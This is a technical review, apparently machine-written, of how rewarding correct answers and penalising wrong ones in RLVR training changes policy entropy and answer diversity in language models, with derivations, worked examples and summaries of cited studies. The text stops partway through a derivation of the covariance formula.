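# How Rewarding Correct Answers and Penalising Wrong Ones Affect Entropy and Diversity in Language Model Training

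## How sampled answers become a training signal, and how diversity is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own sampled answers. An automatic checker marks each answer correct or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested these two parts of the update separately. They found that training only by rewarding correct answers narrowed the range of a model's outputs, while training only by penalising wrong ones largely preserved it.

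How widely that finding applies depends on how an algorithm turns rewards and penalties into updates, and on what counts as diversity in the answers. This section defines the terms needed for both.

### From marks to gradients

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the distribution over answers is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning.

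The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the usual checks: comparing a final answer with a known one, running generated code against unit tests, and testing whether the output obeys a formatting rule. Most experiments on diversity use the first check, on mathematics problems. In that setting, the checker looks only at the final answer and every token in the response gets the same score, so a response that reaches the right number through a faulty argument counts as fully correct.

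Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The basic method, REINFORCE, rests on an identity called the policy gradient, which for a single prompt reads

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The algorithm samples a few answers. For each answer, it computes the change in parameters that would make that answer more likely and multiplies the change by the answer's reward $R$. It then averages the results.

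With few samples this average is very noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) goes through the proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the baseline for an answer does not depend on that answer. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own answers is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the expected reward for the prompt as the ideal baseline. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. With this baseline, the advantage is positive when an answer does better than the model usually does on that prompt and negative when it does worse.

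The baseline also determines whether an update pushes the probability of a sampled answer up or down. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With no baseline, wrong answers have a weight of zero, so the algorithm learns only from correct ones. With a baseline of 0.5, correct answers have a weight of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. The expected gradient is the same in both cases.

Positive-only training, as Zhu and colleagues define it, maximises the total probability of correct answers, and negative-only training minimises the total probability of wrong ones. These totals add up to one, so the two procedures would be identical with exact gradients. Any difference between them in an experiment must come from sampling only a handful of answers per prompt, making several parameter updates on the same batch, and rescaling some updates or cutting them off. Eight samples, for example, will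 contain only a few of the many correct responses a model could write, and raising the probability of those few differs from lowering the probability of a few wrong ones.

### The group-relative advantage

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped this network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The earlier leave-one-out method, described in *Back to Basics* (2024), uses the mean reward of the other $G-1$ answers as the baseline for each answer. Han and Hu show that the two baselines give the same gradient up to a factor of $(G-1)/G$, which can be folded into the learning rate.

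GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ carries the same advantage $A_i$. (The full algorithm also limits how far each token's probability can move in one round of updates, and in its original form it penalises drift away from a reference model.)

When rewards are 0 or 1 this has a simple closed form, which both Mroueh and Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, derive. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers in the group. The mean is then $p$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so that

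$$A_{\text{correct}} = +\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

For groups of eight answers the values are as follows.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total weight on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
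| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal | 0 |

On a hard prompt, where two answers in eight are correct, each success weighs three times as much as each failure. On an easy prompt with six correct the ratio reverses, and the update falls most heavily on the two remaining mistakes. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the group with two correct; the ratio stays at three.)

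The last column follows from subtracting the mean, which makes the positive and negative advantages in a group cancel. Each side has a total weight of $G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same square-root factor for the gradient as a whole. This factor is largest when the model gets half its answers right and shrinks towards zero as the share of right answers approaches zero or one. The version of REINFORCE that Gu and colleagues use for comparison lacks this balance. It gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, so a group of eight with two correct answers has a weight of 2 on the positive side and 6 on the negative. For the same set of answers, the wrong ones can therefore account for very different proportions of the update under fixed rewards and under GRPO.

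A group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no training signal for its prompt, because every reward equals the mean. The closed form is undefined at those two points, but only for answers the group does not contain, as Gu and colleagues point out. Mroueh's analysis includes a small constant in the denominator, which makes the advantages of the answers it does contain exactly zero. Some training recipes discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows a GRPO variant called DAPO and keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

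### Policy entropy

The most common gauge of variety during training is policy entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. Let $q_t(v)$ be the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ of its vocabulary $V$ at position $t$, given the prompt and the text so far. The entropy at that position is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} q_t(v) \log q_t(v),$$

and researchers average this over the tokens of many sampled answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain next token gives 0, an even choice between two tokens gives 0.69, and a choice that falls 99 to 1 gives 0.056. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, use the term entropy collapse for a large fall in this average that ends at a very low level.

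Policy entropy takes little extra computation to record, since the model already computes the probabilities it is based on, and it tracks some kinds of variety. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, under four settings of a term that pushes entropy up or down. At intervals they sampled responses to problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, and computed how many of the short word sequences in those responses were distinct. This measure rose and fell with entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 over the four runs. Because it measures only wording, the experiment shows that a low-entropy model writes repetitive text, but not whether its reasoning has also become repetitive. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy was only loosely related to the share of problems for which at least one of 64 answers was correct,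 with correlations ranging from 0.59 on one mathematics benchmark to −0.32 on a test of instruction following.

One reason token entropy and variety among whole answers can differ widely is that the uncertainty over a whole answer is the sum of the uncertainties at each token. An entropy of 0.05 nats per token looks close to certainty, but over a thousand tokens it adds up to 50 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about $5 \times 10^{21}$ texts. A model with this entropy will almost never write the same response twice, yet all its responses may follow the same method.

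The average also combines tokens that play very different roles. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that RLVR mostly changes the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain, and barely changes the entropy of the rest. At the end of training, the most uncertain fifth of positions still overlapped by more than 86% with the base model's. If lines of reasoning diverge at those few positions, an average over all tokens can stay nearly flat while the branching changes. It can also move just because the model's choice between synonyms has become more or less certain.

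Entropy also combines uncertainty among correct responses with uncertainty among wrong ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) observes that invalid responses to a reasoning problem vastly outnumber valid ones, so entropy, whether per token or over whole responses, can be high simply because a model has many ways of being wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem by two methods, a quarter of the time each, and otherwise makes one of fifty different mistakes. Its entropy falls if training removes the mistakes and keeps both methods, but it also falls if training removes one of the methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) formalises this point by splitting total entropy into parts that belong to correct and to failed responses. A fall in total entropy alone doesn't show which part shrank.

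### Counting answers and strategies

A more direct approach compares finished responses, and in mathematics the easiest feature to compare is the final answer. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) samples 32 responses per problem, groups them by final answer, and computes the answer-level entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of responses that end in answer $j$. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports this quantity beside token-level entropy, and one can be higher where the other is lower. For a model trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works with the probabilities of whole sequences, token-level entropy was lower on the second of two benchmarks than on the first (0.065 against 0.087), but answer-level entropy was higher (4.878 against 1.641). The benchmarks may differ in difficulty, which would account for much of the contrast, but a model can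 evidently be more certain of each token without being more consistent in its final answers.

Most of these problems have exactly one correct answer, so final answers can vary only if some are wrong, and a perfect model would have zero answer-level entropy. A fall in this entropy is no loss on a problem that the model already solves. It may be a loss on a problem that the model has yet to solve, because the model needs a new answer to get it right. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question and found that answer-level entropy fell after RLVR at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never got right. On those questions, the trained model had often settled on a wrong answer.

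Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found something similar during training. For each training question, they counted the distinct final answers the model had produced so far and compared this with the count from the same number of base-model samples. The count is practical because even a large sample contained fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. On questions it had not yet solved, the model produced fewer distinct answers than the base model did, even though a question with only wrong answers generates no reward signal under GRPO. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones, presumably because the model uses the same parameters for all questions. An analysis that treats each prompt separately will miss this spread.

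Token entropy and final answers cannot show whether a model has several ways of reaching the same correct result. Measuring this requires deciding when two solutions use the same strategy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* does this in theory by grouping valid correct responses by core strategy, then separating the entropy across strategies from the entropy of wording within each one. *DyJR* (2026) counts strategies in a controlled case, translating questions into database queries. Its training data contained known families of reasoning, such as drawing up a query plan first or dividing the question into parts. Each family opened with its own identifying phrase, so counting the families in 32 samples required no judgement. Ordinary mathematics solutions have no such labels, so the accuracy of a strategy count depends on how well a person or model sorts them.

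### Pass@k

The measure on which most of the dispute turns is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives an erratic estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute for each problem

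$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the proportion of all possible sets of $k$ answers from the $n$ that contain no correct answer. With $n = 8$, $c = 2$ and $k = 4$, there are 70 such sets, of which 15 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1 - 15/70 = 0.79$. A shortcut is to use the observed success rate of 0.25 and compute $1 - 0.75^4$, which gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and its estimates are too low on average.

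Pass@k can reveal a loss of variety that average accuracy does not show. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With eight attempts per problem, model A almost always finds a correct answer to both, and its pass@8 is $1 - 0.5^8 \approx 0.996$. Model B stays at 0.5 however many attempts it has.

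*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives the general relation. If $\rho$ is a model's success rate on a problem, then for $k$ of at least 2 its average pass@k cannot exceed

$$1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}.$$

At a given average accuracy, this ceiling drops as success rates spread out towards 0 and 1. In the example, the ceiling is 0.996 for the first model, which reaches it, and 0.94 for the second, which falls far short. The paper derived the bound to explain why long supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) lowers pass@k, but it holds for any model.

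Zhu and colleagues interpret pass@1 as a measure of how reliably a model uses what it knows, and pass@k at large $k$ as a measure of how widely it can search. The second interpretation is contested because a model can also succeed by a lucky guess when $k$ is large enough, and comparisons of trained models with their base models depend largely on whether it holds. Pass@k also reflects a loss of variety only if the model becomes less likely to find a correct answer. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@k whether it uses one method or five.

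Pass@k figures from different papers may not be comparable if the papers used different values of $k$ or different sampling temperatures. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning at $k$ of 1, 5 and 10 and found no consistent loss of diversity, whereas Zhu and colleagues tested values up to 256. Sampling temperature controls how flat or sharp the next-token distribution is during generation. Chen and colleagues found for one of their models that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied answers. A model that reinforcement learning has sharpened may therefore do worse at large $k$ partly because the evaluation used a temperature that no longer suits it.

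## What rewarding or penalising one token does to the alternatives

Zhu and colleagues explain their result by how a single update changes the next-token distribution. Because the probabilities sum to one, changing one token's probability also changes the others, and a reward changes them differently from a penalty. This explains what happens after a single sampled token but does not carry over directly to training as a whole, because the reward updates and the penalty updates are identical when averaged over everything the model might sample.

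### The update for one sampled token

Before it assigns probabilities, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's logit, $z_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Suppose the model samples token $a$. The logarithm of its probability is $z_a - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The derivative of this with respect to the sampled token's own logit is $1 - \pi_a$, and with respect to any other logit it is $-\pi_v$. REINFORCE multiplies these derivatives by the advantage $A$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

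$$\Delta z_a = \eta A (1 - \pi_a), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\eta A\, \pi_v \quad (v \neq a).$$

*STARE* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) derives the same expression for GRPO, for tokens that have not hit its clip limits. The derivation treats each logit as a free parameter. In a real model, the update changes shared weights, so it also changes the logits at other positions and for other prompts.

When the advantage is positive, the update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers every other logit, including those of tokens that would also have led to a correct answer. When the advantage is negative, the update lowers the sampled token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability.

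Zhu and colleagues differentiate the token's probability instead of its logarithm, so their formulas have an extra factor of $\pi_a$. They get $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ for the sampled token and $-\pi_a \pi_v$ for the rest. The extra factor changes the size of each logit's update but not its direction. A penalty on a token of probability 0.01 moves its logit by about 0.01 in their formula and by 0.99 in the one above. However, the loss they trained with divides each token's probability by its value at sampling time, which cancels the extra factor at the first update on a batch, so the larger figure is the relevant one for their experiments.

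### Why penalties might preserve variety

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why penalties should do little harm to variety. One is that penalties barely affect tokens the model predicts with near certainty. Most of a wrong answer is ordinary text, and a penalty on a token with probability 0.99 lowers its logit by only 0.01 times the step size, which leaves grammar and common phrasing almost unchanged. However, the factor $1-\pi_a$ shrinks rewards on such tokens just as much. The difference appears when updates repeat, because rewards push a token towards certainty, where each further reward moves its logit less, while penalties push its probability towards zero, where each further penalty moves the logit more.

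They also argue that a penalty hands the freed probability to alternatives that the model already considers plausible. This is true of the logits, but a higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, because the other logits rise too. To first order, an unsampled token $v$ gains probability from a penalty on $a$ only if

$$\pi_v > \sum_u \pi_u^2 - \pi_a.$$

If the penalised token is the most likely one, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so every alternative gains probability. If it is rare, only the likely alternatives gain and the others lose. In the extreme case, called the squeezing effect, most of the freed probability goes to the single most likely output.

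The remaining argument is that negative-only training stops updating on a prompt once the model answers it correctly every time, because there are no wrong answers left to penalise. Positive-only training continues to reward whichever correct answers the model samples.

Many training recipes preserve diversity more directly by adding the policy's entropy to the objective as a bonus. Zhu and colleagues compare the gradient of this bonus with that of a penalty on wrong answers. The bonus changes each logit in proportion to $-\pi_v(\log \pi_v + H)$, where $H$ is the entropy at that position. It therefore lowers the logit of every token whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and raises the rest, regardless of whether those tokens led to a mistake. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bonus moves the three logits by −0.23, +0.09 and +0.14, so the least likely token gets the largest increase.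 A penalty on the top token moves them by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, which preserves the model's ranking of the two alternatives.

They object that the bonus pushes down tokens the model is rightly confident about and pushes up implausible ones. The effect on any single implausible token is tiny. At this entropy, a token with a probability of one in a million gets a push of about 0.00001, but a vocabulary contains very many such tokens. All their own runs, including the negative-only ones, used a small entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.0001. Because every method had the same bonus, it cannot account for the differences between them.

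### When a reward raises entropy and a penalty lowers it

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, show that whether entropy rises or falls depends on both the sign of the advantage and how likely the sampled token was. Entropy falls when a likely token is rewarded or an unlikely one is penalised, and rises when an unlikely token is rewarded or a likely one is penalised.

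The table shows all four cases for a distribution with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Each row gives the result of one logit update, with $\eta A$ equal to +1 for a reward and −1 for a penalty.

| Update | Change in the three logits | New probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.90 |
| Reward the top token | +0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.741, 0.184, 0.075 | 0.73 |
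| Reward the rarest token | −0.6, −0.3, +0.9 | 0.413, 0.279, 0.308 | 1.08 |
| Penalise the top token | −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 | 0.438, 0.441, 0.120 | 0.98 |
| Penalise the rarest token | +0.6, +0.3, −0.9 | 0.710, 0.263, 0.026 | 0.69 |

The penalty in the last row of the table causes the largest loss of entropy. The middle token's logit rises by 0.3, but its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.263 because the top token's logit rises by twice as much.

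The boundary between likely and unlikely tokens depends on the distribution. Hao and colleagues give the change in entropy the sign of $-A(\log \pi_a + H)$, which puts the boundary at $e^{-H}$, or 0.41 in this example. Their formula assumes independent logits and matches the effect of moving only the sampled token's logit. Luo and colleagues also include the movement of all the other logits and prove that there is still exactly one boundary, which is always somewhat higher (about 0.50 here). No token in the example has a probability between the two values, so both analyses classify the tokens the same way.

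Both analyses hold for small steps, and a step of 1 is large. Rewarding the middle token, which has probability 0.3, should raise entropy, and a step of 0.1 does raise it, from 0.898 to 0.915. A step of 1 makes that token the most likely and leaves entropy almost unchanged at 0.89.

The four cases describe real training runs reasonably well. Hao and colleagues compared their formula with the measured change in entropy at individual positions during GRPO training of three models, and found rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.72. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) took the 20% of tokens with the highest probability and the 20% with the lowest, separately for correct and wrong answers, and multiplied the advantages of one set at a time by 5 or by 0.2. Strengthening the rewards on likely tokens made entropy fall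 faster, and strengthening them on unlikely tokens made it rise. Strengthening the penalties had the opposite effects.

Hao and colleagues get from the four cases to an overall trend by noting that a model mostly samples tokens it considers likely, so most rewards lower entropy and most penalties raise it. But sampling frequency alone cannot produce this trend, because Luo and colleagues prove that if every sampled token received the same advantage, the expected first-order change in entropy would be zero. The effects cancel because unlikely tokens are sampled less often but each has a larger effect. In the example, a small reward on the top token lowers entropy at a rate of 0.134 per unit of step size, and rewards on the other two raise it at rates of 0.190 and 0.238. Weighted by how often the model samples each token, the fall is $0.6 \times 0.134 = 0.081$ and the rise is $0.3 \times 0.190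 + 0.1 \times 0.238 = 0.081$.

To first order, entropy therefore changes only when tokens' advantages are correlated with their probabilities, for instance when the likely tokens are also the ones that lead to correct answers. The covariance formula quantifies this relation.

### Two objectives with one expected gradient

For a given prompt, the total probability of correct answers, $P_c$, and that of wrong ones, $P_w$, add up to one, as the previous section noted. The positive-only and negative-only objectives, $P_c$ and $-P_w$, therefore differ only by a constant, and

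$$\nabla P_c = -\nabla P_w.$$

If the same three probabilities (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) belong to three complete answers and only the likeliest is wrong, positive-only and negative-only training change the logits by the same amounts on average. Positive-only training changes the logits by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1 when it samples the answer with probability 0.3, and by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9 when it samples the one with probability 0.1. It changes nothing when it samples the wrong answer. Weighted by probability, the average changes are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Negative-only training changes the logits only when it samples the wrong answer, which happens with probability 0.6. Those changes are −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, so the averages over all samples are also −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06.

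Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones produce the same average update, but their individual updates differ. Each reward for one correct answer lowers the logit of the other, so both logits rise only when averaged over many samples. Each penalty on the wrong answer raises both correct answers' logits. Zhu and colleagues describe this pattern, which is a property of single updates. With exact gradients, both kinds of training would have the same effect on entropy. Entropy would rise in this example, because the most likely answer is wrong, and would fall if the most likely answer were the only correct one.

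The optimiser and continued positive-only updates on solved prompts are also sources of the observed difference, along with those named in the previous section (few samples, repeated updates on a batch, and rescaled or clipped updates). Zhu and colleagues' comparison does not separate these causes.

Their written loss breaks the equality in another way too. It divides each answer's contribution by its length $T$, so that a token in a 100-token answer counts four times as much as one in a 400-token answer. Positive-only training then follows the gradient of the expected value of $1/T$ over correct answers, and negative-only training follows minus the same gradient over wrong ones. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

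$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{T(y)}\right],$$

which pushes towards shorter answers. Compared with negative-only training, positive-only training on this loss has a built-in preference for brevity, even with unlimited samples.

Tang and colleagues observed that answers grew shorter under positive-only training and longer under negative-only training. They attribute this to the rewards, which favour the most efficient route to a correct answer. The objective of their proposed method sums the token terms without dividing by each answer's length. If their positive-only and negative-only runs did the same, length normalisation cannot explain the changes in length. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch, as some recipes do, would largely restore the equality, because it gives every token in the batch the same weight.

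### The effect of sampling only a few answers

A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as the previous section explained. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 gives positive-only training and a baseline of 1 gives negative-only training. Work on baselines in ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore directly relevant to the puzzle.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) set out to show that baselines affect more than the noise of the gradient. For each state of the policy, they computed the baseline $b^*$ that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate, then trained with $b^* + \epsilon$ or $b^* - \epsilon$. Both choices have the same expected gradient. They also have the same variance, because the variance is quadratic in the baseline with its minimum at $b^*$. Standard optimisation theory would therefore predict similar learning.

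They tested this on a three-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions (arms) and receives a reward for each choice. The arms had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy put nearly 88% of its probability on the worst one. With $\epsilon = 1/2$, the low baseline made the policy settle quickly on a single arm, which in some of the fifteen runs was the second-best one. With the high baseline, every run reached the best arm, though more slowly.

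This happens because sampled actions determine each update, and the update changes which actions the agent samples next. With a low baseline, most sampled actions get a positive weight, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the actions it has just taken. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most get a negative weight, so the agent moves away from its recent choices and tries others.

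The same pattern appeared in a 10 by 10 grid divided into four rooms, where goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 were nearer to the start than the goal worth 1. Averaged over 50 runs, entropy fell faster with low baselines, and with the lowest baseline the agent ended up reaching no goal. High baselines kept entropy up and tended to lead to more reward, but the policy did not fully converge to the best route.

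This is the best evidence that sampling a few actions at a time can by itself make rewards narrow a policy more than penalties do. It has limits as an explanation of language model training. Most of the experiments used the natural policy gradient, which divides each action's update by its probability and so takes very large steps on rare actions, although the bandit results were qualitatively similar with the ordinary gradient. Step size also matters. In a two-armed bandit with a baseline of −1, the share of runs that got stuck on the wrong arm rose from 5% to 14% and then 22% as the step size increased. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up, proves that the variance of the natural policy gradient is unbounded with or without a baseline, and concludes that a good baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive.

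With rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0, wrong answers have no weight in the update, so positive-only training on a prompt cannot make the model converge on a wrong answer to that prompt. It can still make the model converge on one of several correct answers, without reducing accuracy on that prompt.

### Updates on prompts the model has solved

The objective does not penalise such a lock-in. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that gives only correct answers gets the maximum score. A policy that always repeats one correct answer therefore scores the same as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

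If all three answers in the running example are correct, the exact gradient is zero, but rewarding a single sampled answer still moves the policy. One such update with step size 1 lowers entropy from 0.90 to 0.81 on average. With step size 0.1, the drop is less than 0.001, so this drift is serious only if steps are large or very numerous.

Penalties cause a similar drift on a prompt where every answer is wrong. One step of size 1 lowers entropy to 0.84 on average. Noise narrows the distribution in both cases, but the two cases become common at different stages of training. As the model improves, positive-only training makes more updates on prompts the model has already solved, while negative-only training has fewer mistakes to penalise. Zhu and colleagues gave each correct answer a fixed weight of +1, so solved prompts kept producing updates. Positive-only training also had the highest share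 of fully solved prompts in each batch.

This cannot be the whole explanation. GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group are correct, and entropy still fell considerably in their GRPO runs. Hao and colleagues trained only on correct answers in a GRPO setting, and entropy collapsed quickly. If they kept GRPO's usual advantages, groups with only correct answers contributed nothing there either. Isolating the effect of these groups would require comparing a positive-only run that skips them with one that does not, and neither study made that comparison.

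### Updates on answers from an older policy

For the two gradients to be equal, the answers must also come from the policy being updated. Zhu and colleagues describe their training as on-policy, meaning that it meets this condition, but they sampled answers for batches of 1,024 prompts and updated the model in mini-batches of 256. After the first update, the remaining answers came from a slightly older policy.

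Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study what a baseline $V$ does when this gap is large. In their setting a fixed older policy $\mu$ supplies the answers, and the algorithm follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(r(y) - V)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

Now the baseline changes the expected gradient, and with it the policy that training ends up with. For free logits they prove that everything depends on whether $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the average reward of the older policy. If it is, training converges to

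$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\big(\mu(y)(r(y) - V) - \tau\big)^+}{V^\mu - V},$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values by zero and the constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the example with one wrong answer at 0.6 and correct answers at 0.3 and 0.1, $V^\mu = 0.4$. For positive-only training ($V = 0$), the formula gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Their ratio stays at three to one, so the policy keeps all its variety among correct answers. With $V = 0.2$ the split becomes 0.9 to 0.1, and with $V = 0.3$ the rarer correct answer disappears. With $V = 1$ there are only penalties. Each penalty raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the likelier one pulls further ahead with every step until it has all the probability.

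With a fixed set of old answers, rewards preserve variety and penalties destroy it, which is the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found. Penalties destroy variety because they redistribute probability "by the model's prior", which was supposed to protect it.

Experiments support the theory. In a bandit with 100 arms, the number of arms the final policy used fell abruptly to one when the baseline reached the older policy's average reward. Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, refreshing the sampling policy only every 250 steps. They set the baseline to the group's mean reward plus a shift. With a shift of zero or more, accuracy eventually collapsed and entropy fell. This collapse occurred in all seven runs with a shift of zero. Training remained stable with a shift of −0.1, which slightly favours the correct answers.

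The algebra in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) helps explain why such a small shift matters. Shifting the baseline by $\delta$ adds $-\delta$ times the gradient of every sampled answer, right or wrong. When the answers come from the current policy, these gradients average to zero. When the answers come from an older policy, a negative shift adds a steady pull towards that policy, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this pull as a supervised fine-tuning term. A positive shift adds a push away from the older policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that this push can continue indefinitely, since a model can always lower the logits of old wrong answers further.

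Researchers have tested the reuse of older answers most directly of the possible causes in language models, and its effect is in the wrong direction to explain why positive-only training narrowed the output. The two sets of experiments are compatible because their conditions differ. Zhu and colleagues reused answers for a few updates rather than 250. Their loss also multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, which partly corrects for the age of the sample. Arnal and colleagues deliberately left out that correction.

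### Clipping, normalisation and the optimiser

Clipping affects rewards and penalties at different limits, so it can break the equality even for fresh answers that training reuses only briefly. It has no effect on the first update, when the ratio of new to old probability is exactly 1. Luo and colleagues therefore think that changing the clip limits has little effect when training stays on-policy. Experiments that varied the two limits separately found an effect on entropy.

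Normalisation is a less likely cause. *GradAlign* (2026) finds that dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the direction of the expected gradient when rewards take three or more values, but proves that the direction stays the same when they take only two, as they do here. The division does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. But normalisation cannot explain the contrast between the two single-sign methods, because Zhu and colleagues switched it off for both. They did so because subtracting the mean from identical rewards would have left no signal.

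The optimiser may matter more. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Positive-only and negative-only training have the same average gradient but different noise, so Adam would take steps of different sizes for the two, and their average updates would no longer be equal. Neither Chung and colleagues nor Arnal and colleagues address this possibility.

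A direct test of the sampling explanation would train the same model both ways, with a single update per batch and no division by answer length, and increase the number of answers per prompt from 8 to several hundred. If having too few samples causes the difference, the two entropy curves should move closer together as the number of answers grows.

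## Why entropy falls on average: the covariance account and its tests

As the previous section showed, entropy can fall steadily only if the tokens a model considers likely also tend to have higher advantages. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express this condition as a covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. They use it to explain why entropy falls in most training runs. They tested this explanation by tracking the covariance during training and by limiting updates on the tokens that contribute most to it.

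### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from the entropy at one position, $H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$. When a softmax produces the probabilities, the derivative of $H$ with respect to the logit $z_v$ is $-\pi_v(\log \pi_v + H)$. Small changes $\Delta z_v$ in the logits therefore change entropy by

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi_v\,(\log \pi_v + H)\,\Delta z_v.$$

The average of $\log \pi_v$ over the model's own samples is $-H$, so the bracket is a token's log-probability minus the average log-probability. This makes the sum a covariance over tokens drawn from the policy:

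$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}(\log \pi_v,\ \Delta z_v).$$

The next step is to work out how training changes the logits. Averaging the REINFORCE update over every token the model might sample gives $\Delta z_v = \eta\, \pi_v A_v$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A_v$ is the average advantage of answers that continue with token $v$. This requires advantages that average to zero at that position. Substituting it gives

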